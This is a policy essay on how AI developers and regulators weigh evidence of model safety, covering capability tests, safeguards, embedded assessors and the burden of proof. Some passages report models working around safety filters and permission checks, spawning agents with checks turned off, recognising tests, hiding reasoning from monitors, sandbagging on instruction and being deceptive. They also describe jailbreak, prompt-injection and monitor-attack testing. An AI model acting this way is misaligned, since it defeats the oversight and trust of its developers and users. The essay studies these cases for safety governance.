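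Automated tests have become less useful for showing that a model lacks a skill, because the best models now pass many of them. Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's threshold for notable capability on both long virology tasks. It scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology knowledge, on which experts averaged 0.22. It mostly failed a test concerning the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, meeting all five grading criteria for only one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic starts to be concerned only at ten out of ten, although a real attacker would need only one. Anthropic warns that the grading can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might, so the result is weak evidence in either direction. It plans to drop the test.

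A model's failure on a test shows only that it could not do the task with the effort the testers made. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 50 attempts on average. Testers who try ten times have an 82 percent chance of seeing no success, but someone who tries 200 times has a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one. Better instructions, extra tools or further training can also raise the success rate. Because a refusal can look like a lack of ability, Anthropic ran many of its biology tests on an earlier version without safety training. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

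### Trials of how much a model helps people

Developers can measure the danger more directly by giving some people the model and comparing their work with that of people without it. Anthropic did this in 2025 for Claude Opus 4. Participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon averaged 63 percent with the model and 25 percent with only the internet, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points on each average, so the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, since both averages are unlikely to be that far off at once. Still, the trial could not distinguish well between a model that helps a little and one that helps enormously.

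The 2026 system card describes a smaller exercise on a harmless task. Two specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Anthropic agreed with the firm that ran the exercise that "specialists retain a modest edge", which would suggest that the model cannot fully replace expertise.

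Five teams are too few to show that expertise made a difference. Even if it made none, the two specialist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in ten, so that result would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The actual result was less clear, because the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure.

Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The 95 percent confidence interval for this share runs from 40 to 97 percent. No team worked without the model, so these answers are opinions about what would have happened.

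A larger trial would narrow these intervals, but it would cost more and take longer, and a developer may release its next model before the results are ready. Harmless substitute tasks also provide incomplete evidence, since protecting a crop and attacking people require different skills.

### Comparison with earlier models

Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model as "not more capable overall than our most capable general-access model", Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, meaning the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. It found no new worrying tendencies in Opus 5 and gave it the same rating. Such comparisons save work because Anthropic may skip expensive tests, such as trials of how much a model helps people, for models that do not advance the frontier of capability.

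By 1 September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low, because disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The change came from its August risk report, which covered all of its models as of mid-July, including Fable 5. When a developer bases a new model's rating on an older model's, any mistake in the older rating carries over, as flaws in predicate devices did to new medical devices.

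The result also depends on which model the developer chooses for comparison. In Anthropic's automated tests of behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic reported both comparisons, but a developer that reported only the one with Mythos 5 could truthfully call its new model an improvement.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, contains a formal rule for such comparisons. It lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular systemic risk if four conditions hold:

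- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause that harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in design, capabilities, behaviour, uses or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

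The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed the full risk assessment. The developer must also know that model well, which the Code assumes if the developer made it.

A developer that meets these conditions can skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise expects for that risk, and does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. If the reference model no longer qualifies, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped. The Code's approach is stricter than a 510(k), in which FDA assumes the predicate is safe. But the Code accepts older models that never went through its full assessment, much as device law accepted predicates from before 1976.

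The benchmark condition is hard to apply because chance alone can raise some of a new model's scores. If a developer compares two equally capable models on ten independent benchmarks, the new one has only about a one in a thousand chance of scoring lower on all ten. In practice, whether a model meets the condition therefore depends on how large a margin counts as "negligible". Anthropic's virology results show how large that margin might have to be. Mythos 5 scored higher than Opus 5 on the updated version of the test (0.59 to 0.55) but lower on the older version (0.56 to 0.59). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, but a margin wide enough to ignore them could also hide a real gain of several points.

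Comparing a new model with its predecessor cannot show that the new model is low risk if its capabilities have jumped. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The safety record of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could not have shown how dangerous that ability would be. Astra also followed security restrictions better than Sol but was harder to monitor, so it was safer in one respect and less safe in another.

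### Safeguards

Developers increasingly concede that a model is dangerous and argue that their safeguards make it safe enough to release. This argument cannot remove a model from the AI Act's systemic-risk class, but it is central to developers' own policies. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, before it makes a model with critical capabilities generally available. A company governance body must approve the safety case, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies.

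Anthropic says only this much about its cybersecurity safeguards for one model: "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1." A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model gives help it is meant to refuse. The claim is based on attempts by Anthropic's staff and outside testers to break the safeguards. Its strength depends on how hard they tried, as with a capability test that a model fails, and many more people can try after release.

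OpenAI also reports results for a related danger, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect a model that reads it. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of these indirect attacks, up from 96.23 percent, which cuts the failure rate by a factor of 18. But if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 330 would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's own attack program generated the attacks, and human attackers may find methods it missed. For some jailbreak tests, OpenAI partly addressed this problem by using a separate attack program that had not been used to train Astra.

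Some safeguards also depend on one model being less capable than another. When Fable 5's biology filter detects a risky request, it passes the request to Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as less capable in biology. This is a sensible way to keep serving users flagged by mistake, but it protects the public only if Opus 5 is too weak to help an attacker.

### Experience in use

AI developers can monitor their products more closely than most manufacturers can. While its own staff were using Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks. In very rare cases, it also started other AI agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic reported that these events occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" (model responses) and that the model was trying to finish its user's task. Ten million completions could include almost a thousand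 such events, so the rate means little without the total number of completions and a measure of how serious each event was.

When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This comparison is fairer than one between separate deployment records, because differences in the work do not distort it. But by the rule of three, a failure that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still happen as often as once in 18,000 tasks, and people may give a popular model far more tasks than that every day. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI updated it to emphasise that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

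The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating show that experience can also count against a developer. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests by two outside evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access, while the security company Irregular had intended to keep its tests isolated. OpenAI said that the tests used reduced safeguards and did not reflect ordinary use. That is a fair reason not to generalize directly from the incidents to customers' use, but the developers' evidence of safety also comes from artificial tests.

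### When developers could not rule a danger out

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4. These include stronger security against theft of the model and filters against misuse for weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model had reached the threshold requiring these protections, but unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out. Developers have since made several similar decisions.

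| Date | Developer | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections | It activated them |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Its models were approaching the High level in biology | It strengthened safeguards and security, and expanded testing |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but this was much less clear than for earlier models | It restricted access to research biology |
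| Before September 2026 | OpenAI | Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity | It tightened controls on its own use of the model |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, with some uncertainty | It kept the restrictions on biology |

OpenAI strengthened its protections for Astra before concluding that the model met the Critical threshold. It encrypted copies of the model, monitored all its work that involved tools, and paused any work that did not meet the new rules. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, concluded from further evidence that the model did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, its staff would have used the model for longer with weaker protections.

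gentic.news argues that thresholds like CB-2 are biased towards a finding of "not crossed", because uncertain evidence leaves a model below the line by default. It suggests intermediate warning levels that would make uncertainty count in favour of caution. Google already uses something similar. Its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports that the model reached an alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a further change, "Tracked Capability Levels", which make the company assess and reduce a risk once it is significant but not yet critical.

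Precautions are more credible than a reassuring statement because they have drawbacks for the developer. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic admitted that its safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests. But precautions can also weaken the incentive to find out how dangerous a model is. Under its stated policy, Anthropic may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. That saves effort, but the answer still matters if the safeguards fail or someone steals the model.

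OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved its planned October release. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, said the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

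This decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can produce results the company does not want, since it gave up or delayed sales because of one. It also shows the danger of assuming that a model is low risk because it resembles an earlier one. Early in September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, but the next version, with nearly the same name, failed its tests within the month.

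### Models that recognise tests

Developers who rely on behavioural tests assume that the model would act the same way in ordinary use. Models sometimes recognise a test and may then behave better than usual. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes reasoned about how graders or monitors would judge it, and in some cases acted on that reasoning in ways that made the test results less meaningful.

Suppose a well-behaved model passes a test 95 percent of the time. A badly behaved model passes 95 percent of the time if it recognises the test and 20 percent if it does not. If the badly behaved model never recognises the test, the well-behaved one is almost 5 times as likely to pass. This likelihood ratio falls to 1.2 if the badly behaved model recognises four tests out of five, because it then passes 80 percent of the time. In that case, more tests of the same kind would add very little evidence.

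Developers can look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. But OpenAI reported that Astra could control that reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform without being caught, it succeeded. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Both companies mostly measured what the models could do when asked, and neither showed that its models routinely hide misbehaviour. Still, a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is now weaker evidence of low risk than it was.

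### Outside assessors

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has supported several of Anthropic's conclusions. In 2025 it agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. For that review, METR saw unredacted material, including a draft critique by Anthropic staff. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions behind the argument, but could not publish the answers. In 2026, Anthropic reported that METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model was well below the level of its human researchers.

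For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. METR stated that the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers can therefore tell whether missing information might have changed the result.

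In October 2026, METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI built its monitoring of customers' use of Astra on the same design, so these results also matter for its public safeguards, unless it has fixed the flaws in both systems.

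Assessors used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a company that studies whether models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also pointed out that much of the risk depends on a developer's controls, which outsiders cannot assess by testing a model alone.

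In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. OpenAI chose METR, Apollo, the nonprofit Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table shows three of the arrangements.

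| Assessor | Scale | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Training, evaluations and internal use, within an agreed scope | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A few models, including at least one internal one, and selected tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

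Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions that Apollo will examine at OpenAI, all about whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. One is whether training rewards such behaviour, which nobody could establish by testing only the finished model.

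In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the company's new safety programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the company had not kept its promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides on each request for more access.

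Transluce has some protection against these limits. It accepts computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI but no other payment. It will also publish which requests OpenAI granted and which it refused, so readers can tell when something is missing because OpenAI refused a request. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit, because Apollo traced the Hugging Face break-in to the period before release. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but the public and OpenAI's competitors will not see the results about internal-only models.

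Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay protects the public when the problem is a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify when assessors find that a model deceives its users, because customers may keep relying on the model in the meantime.

METR's staff work at Anthropic by agreement, and METR's only power is to publish what it finds. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or end their visit, and they report to an authority that can order changes. The European AI Office, which can also order changes, has organised a workshop on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models.

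## How the burden of proof for AI safety claims could be structured

Saying that AI developers should bear the burden of proof still leaves a regulator to decide who must bring evidence, who runs the tests, which duties apply before it rules, when an acceptance lapses, and how strong the evidence must be. It can combine these choices in many ways. For example, the EU makes AI developers argue that a model is low risk, whereas the Financial Stability Oversight Council has to make its own case against a company.

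### Who brings evidence and who runs the tests

Regulators usually require firms to provide the evidence because firms know their products best. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds the same reasoning behind many proposals for AI. It also proves that, for some kinds of rule, no mechanism perfectly separates the developers who comply from those who do not.

Requiring firms to provide evidence works badly when they prefer not to look for it, as the turbine owners did. A regulator therefore also needs the power to test. EPA used that power on the turbines, and the European Commission now has it over general-purpose AI models.

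Leaving all the tests to the firm is risky, as the German banks' low estimates of their own loan risk showed. But a regulator that relies only on its own models can also make mistakes, as the Federal Reserve did with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. For methyl ethyl ketone, EPA let the petitioners model exposure and checked the most important results. This combination is probably the most practical approach for AI, since a regulator with few staff could repeat only the tests that decide the case.

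Mätzler reported that the European AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The office is also considering outside evaluators who would work inside developers' companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites proposals for a January workshop and asks who should grade the evaluators, whether individuals should rotate, and on what grounds a developer could redact a report. The EU has therefore not yet settled how such evaluators would work.

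### While the question is open, and after an acceptance

The rule that applies during a dispute determines who gains from delay. The FDA kept clearing metal-on-metal hips through 510(k) for more than two decades after it put them in class III, so manufacturers had little reason to run the trials that premarket approval would have required. If the stricter rule applies during the dispute, as under the AI Act, the developer has a reason to file good evidence quickly, but the regulator can take its time.

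A deadline helps get a prompt answer from the regulator. FDA had a reason to answer Harrison.ai's petition unusually quickly, because the petition would have been granted automatically if the agency had not responded in time. Automatic approval would be dangerous for a model that might help someone build a weapon, since an understaffed regulator could approve it by accident. It would be safer to require a regulator that misses the deadline to publish its reasons.

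A regulator can accept a claim indefinitely, for a fixed term, or until something changes. The Council set no time limit or conditions when it released GE Capital, AIG and Prudential. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) proposes approving an AI system only for a set "deployment window" and revoking the approval sooner if new evidence undermines it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) sketches a case that allows for one year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for further training with about 10 percent of the original compute. The developer has to make a new case once the model exceeds those limits.

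### How strong the evidence must be

No test makes a regulator certain, so it needs a rule for deciding under doubt. Let p be the probability that a model is low risk, given all the evidence. Let C_miss be the cost of wrongly accepting the claim and C_over the cost of wrongly refusing it. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_miss, and refusing has an expected cost of p × C_over. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

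p > C_miss ÷ (C_miss + C_over)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 19 ÷ 20, or 95 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50 percent. C_miss includes only harm that the stricter duties would have prevented, because any other harm would happen whichever class the model was in.

Suppose the regulator starts from even odds that a model is low-risk and uses tests that 80 percent of low-risk models and 20 percent of risky ones pass. Each independent pass then multiplies the odds by 4. Two passes give odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent, just short of the threshold, and three give 64 to 1, or 98 percent. The table shows how much these results depend on the tests being independent.

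| Tests passed | Independent tests | Half of a risky model's chance of passing comes from a shared flaw | Tests that always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 85% | 80% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 80% |

In the middle case, a risky model still has a 20 percent chance of passing any one test, but half of that chance comes from a flaw that lets it pass them all, for example because the model can detect tests of this kind. The third pass slightly lowers the probability that the model is low-risk, because a low-risk model sometimes fails by bad luck and a model that benefits from the flaw never fails. A regulator should therefore ask for tests that would go wrong for different reasons.

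The even starting odds are also an assumption. A regulator that starts at 20 percent reaches only 94 percent after three independent passes and needs a fourth. The formula also assumes that a model is either low risk or not, that the regulator can put both costs on one scale, and that it wants to minimise the average cost. The last assumption is doubtful for catastrophes, because a society cannot make up for a very large loss by being right in other cases.

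A regulator can also ask for another test, an option the formula leaves out. If C_over is €5 million and C_miss is €95 million, then after two passes the expected cost is €5.6 million for accepting and €4.7 million for refusing. A further test that settled the question would be worth up to €4.7 million.

Good monitoring lowers the threshold. If harm builds up evenly over a year and the regulator can correct a mistake within a month, C_miss falls from 19 to about 1.6 times C_over, and the threshold falls from 95 to 61 percent. If a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, the regulator loses this ability to correct a mistake because nobody can recall the copies. For this reason, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues for more thorough risk assessments before such releases.

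### Requiring developers to show safety first

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a limit for each kind of harm and require developers to show that they stay below it. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. The 95 percent threshold differs from these limits because it sets how sure the regulator has to be that a developer stays below them. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) goes further and proposes prohibiting AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer has affirmative evidence of safety.

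The main argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they create the risk, profit from it and can study it most easily. If the government had to prove that a model was dangerous, developers would gain from knowing less about their own models, and the proof might come only from a disaster. Other dangerous industries already work this way. In the US, for example, reactor designers must show that their designs would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. AI developers have also not set clear limits for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25 percent on defining tolerable risk in terms that outsiders can verify.

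Developers would usually present their evidence as a safety case, which starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments developers could make: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, controls prevent it from causing one, it reliably behaves safely even when it could cause one, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. They expect developers to move through these in order as models become more powerful, and the later arguments are harder to check.

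Critics object that developers would have to prove a negative. In one example, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million years without such an event to rule that out. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody has comparable data on the parts of a language model. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that tests of a model's outputs cannot show that it has no hidden dangers, or none that emerge only over long tasks. Miotti and Wasil themselves concede that experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety".

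A developer can partly meet this objection by proving a narrower claim with a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues suggest establishing that margin by showing that a model fails even easier versions of a dangerous task. The case for methyl ethyl ketone succeeded in a similar way, with exposures at about a fifth of the safe level. But this works mainly for weaker models. Clymer and colleagues expect that a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would have some of the dangerous abilities, so developers of the most capable models might be unable to meet the burden. Supporters can reply that such models should then not be released, but that would mean losing the benefits of any that were safe.

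Safety cases can also mislead the people who review them, because the developer writes the argument and may leave out a danger that nobody else notices. An inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft identified the same weakness. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", with public funding to make their effort comparable to the developer's, and that evaluators hear both. They cite the FDA's advisory committees as a partial model. In 2001, an FDA panel voted against a lower risk class for metal hip implants, and later evidence supported the panel's decision.

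Regulators may lack the staff to review safety cases. Buhl and colleagues warn that each case needs its own review, that outsiders may struggle to scrutinise long technical documents, and that a regulator may come to depend on the industry's expertise. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

### Requiring government to show added danger

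Defenders of open models often argue that regulators should act only on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it. An analyst identifies the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence that open models add to the risk, how easily the added risk can be defended against, and the remaining uncertainties. They applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They recommend that policymakers consider further interventions once research shows that the added risk is significant.

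There is a strong argument for this position. Restricting a model that repeats what anyone can read on Wikipedia burdens users and researchers without protecting anyone. Comparison may also be the only option when nobody can quantify absolute safety. For such cases, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests claiming that a system is at least as safe as its predecessor or another comparator.

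The burden on developers matters too. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of an open model has little ability to monitor or prohibit what others do with it, so a duty to control later uses may be impossible to meet. The European Commission's guidelines limit the burden on companies that adapt someone else's model. Such a company generally takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

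The weakness of this position is that missing evidence counts in favour of release. The six incomplete studies did not show whether open models add risk. With so little evidence, the answer depends almost entirely on who has the burden of proof, as it does for a little-studied chemical. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework also leaves out risks that nobody has thought of.

Findings about marginal risk can also go out of date quickly. In 2024, Kapoor and his co-authors judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, partly because they assumed defenders would keep better tools than attackers. By September 2026, OpenAI had a closed model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Releasing an open model with the same ability could therefore add much more risk than the 2024 finding suggests.

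Another problem is the choice of baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) asks whether the baseline should include existing AI systems and, if so, whose. If each company counts its competitors' models, all of them can justify recklessness by pointing to one another. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety policy formally allowed the company to justify deployment by comparison with competitors, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk rises unnoticed because the baseline keeps moving. If ten successive models each add 10 percent to the risk of the one before, the total rises to 2.6 times its original level.

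A fixed baseline avoids this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies where possible, and then how much the models add. Suppose an attack requires three steps, which succeed 10, 5 and 20 percent of the time without AI. The whole attack then succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. If AI doubles the chance of success at the second step, it adds one more success per 1,000 attempts. Such estimates rely heavily on expert judgement. To check one expert reviewer, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him. A regulator could check its own reviewers the same way.

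Marginal risk is useful for estimating C_miss even if the government does not have to prove it. The benefits of open models belong in C_over, the loss from a wrongful refusal. If those benefits doubled C_over, a threshold of 95 percent would fall to about 90 percent.

### Burdens that rise with capability

Many proposals make the burden rise with a model's capability. This follows from the error-cost formula, because wrongly accepting a more capable model does more damage. If wrongly accepting a model is 19 times as bad as wrongly refusing one, a regulator starting from even odds needs three of the independent tests described above. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 percent and the regulator needs four. Developers of weak models, many of them small, would have little to prove. Buhl and colleagues similarly conclude that safety cases are worthwhile for the highest-risk systems,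 which few companies can afford to build.

For open models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring when a release exceeds the best closed models. Under the framework, a model adds little risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. But the framework cautions that a comparison at release is not enough, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections, and it recommends new tests after certain changes.

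A regulator has to know how capable a model is before it can decide how much evidence to demand. The EU first filters models by training compute, but compute is only a rough guide to capability, and developers can aim just below the threshold.

The EU's definition also has a moving baseline, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. A new model as dangerous as last year's leading model could therefore qualify for the lighter class just because the leading models have since improved. Adding a fixed limit for each dangerous capability to this comparison would prevent this.

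### A hypothetical filing

A hypothetical developer has trained a language model specialised in translation, with 110 billion parameters, on 20 trillion pieces of text. By the usual estimate, training took 6 × 110 billion × 20 trillion operations, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵, so the EU presumes that the model is among the most advanced. The developer claims that the model is far behind the leaders. If the model could only transcribe speech, the developer could argue that the rules for general-purpose models did not apply at all, but the model also summarises documents, writes code and answers questions.

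| The developer submits | A reviewer should ask for | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate of training compute and an explanation of the method | Records of every training run, including later ones | Unreported training that closed the gap with the leaders |
| An average of 60 points on eight broad benchmarks, where the best models average 90 | Every result, including tests left out of the filing, and scores after fine-tuning and with tools | A score close to the leaders' on a dangerous skill |
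| A description of the training data, mostly translated documents | The share of the data that stronger models wrote | Tests showing that the model learned advanced general skills from that data |
| A plan to sell access through its own website | Any plans to add tools or publish the weights | Planned changes that would probably close the gap |

The word "specialised" is weak evidence, because customers can use a translation model for other things. The scores are more informative, but only if the testers tried hard to raise them. If fine-tuning and better tools lifted the average from 60 to 74, the remaining gap of 16 points would still support the claim, but a gap of 3 points could disappear with a different choice of benchmarks.

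The average could also hide a dangerous strength. If the model scored 88 on finding software flaws and the leading models scored 90, a reviewer should reject the claim even if the model were poor at everything else. The developer might challenge the rejection in court, because the AI Act does not specify whether a model must match the leaders overall or in one area.

The European Commission's published text of Article 52 sets no probability that the developer must reach, but it treats a successful claim as exceptional. A reviewer might therefore start by giving the claim a 20 percent chance of being true and require 95 percent to accept it. The evidence would then have to be at least 76 times as likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Four independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would be enough, but three would not. Four benchmarks with similar questions would not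 be independent, so a better set would combine benchmarks, an outside laboratory's attempt to fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks, a trial of how much the model helps people, and an analysis of its training data.

If the Commission accepted the claim, it could attach these conditions:

- A developer that relied on forecasts submits the actual results within a month of finishing training.
- The acceptance ends after a year, or sooner if the developer trains the model further with more than 10 percent of the original compute, adds powerful tools or publishes the weights.
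- The developer reports serious incidents and any new test in which the model comes close to the leaders.
- The Commission publishes a summary of the evidence and its reasons.

Developers must already report substantial changes, and the Commission can later designate an accepted model on other grounds, such as its reach. The fixed term, the 10 percent limit and the published summary would be new. Ending an acceptance when the developer publishes the weights would be too late to protect anyone, so the developer should have to apply before publishing.

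### What regulators have already tried

| Safeguard | Closest practice elsewhere | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Test plans registered in advance | Registration of clinical trials | Proposal |
| Disclosure of all results | FDA petitioners must submit unfavourable data they know of | The Commission can demand documents, but a duty to publish every result is only a proposal |
| Independent replication | EPA checked exposure models and ordered turbine tests | Some developers admit outside assessors by agreement, and the Commission can run its own tests |
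| Penalties for bad evidence | Banks need more capital if their trading models prove inaccurate | The EU can impose fines and reverse an acceptance |
| Expiry on material change | A significant change to a device requires a new 510(k) | The Commission's guidelines require a new notification, but automatic expiry is only a proposal |
| An opposing risk case | FDA's expert panels | Proposal |

Medical journals began to require registration of clinical trials in 2005, so that researchers could not quietly drop unwelcome results. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would file its tests, pass marks and stopping rule before seeing any scores. Regulators could then give a pass its full weight as evidence, because the developer could not have picked it from several hidden attempts. Methods for testing AI change quickly, so developers would need to be able to amend their plans, giving a date and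 a reason for each change.

Registration would also reveal choices that developers can now keep private. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers do not have to disclose how they decided when to stop testing or what counted as conclusive. Her proposed public taxonomy would make these choices visible without dictating them. A taxonomy would be easier to introduce than registration but would give less protection, because developers could still make the choices after seeing the results.

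Disclosing results does not help much if nobody can repeat the tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a model refuses 99 percent of attempts to get around its safeguards. To check it, an outsider would need the attempts, the grading rules, the principles used in training and the model version tested. Developers typically withhold the attempts and omit the grading rules. They have a good reason not to publish working attacks, but could share them in confidence with a regulator or an assessor.

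Penalties deter misleading filings only if the regulator catches enough of them. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum for a company with a turnover below €500 million is therefore €15 million. If such a company could save €5 million by misleading the Commission, even the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of detection exceeded one in three. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, so a chance above one in 60 would be enough for the same saving. The AI Office's new channels for complaints and whistleblowers should make detection more likely. Penalising honest mistakes too, as bank regulators do with trading models, would encourage careful testing but could also stop small developers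 with good cases from filing.
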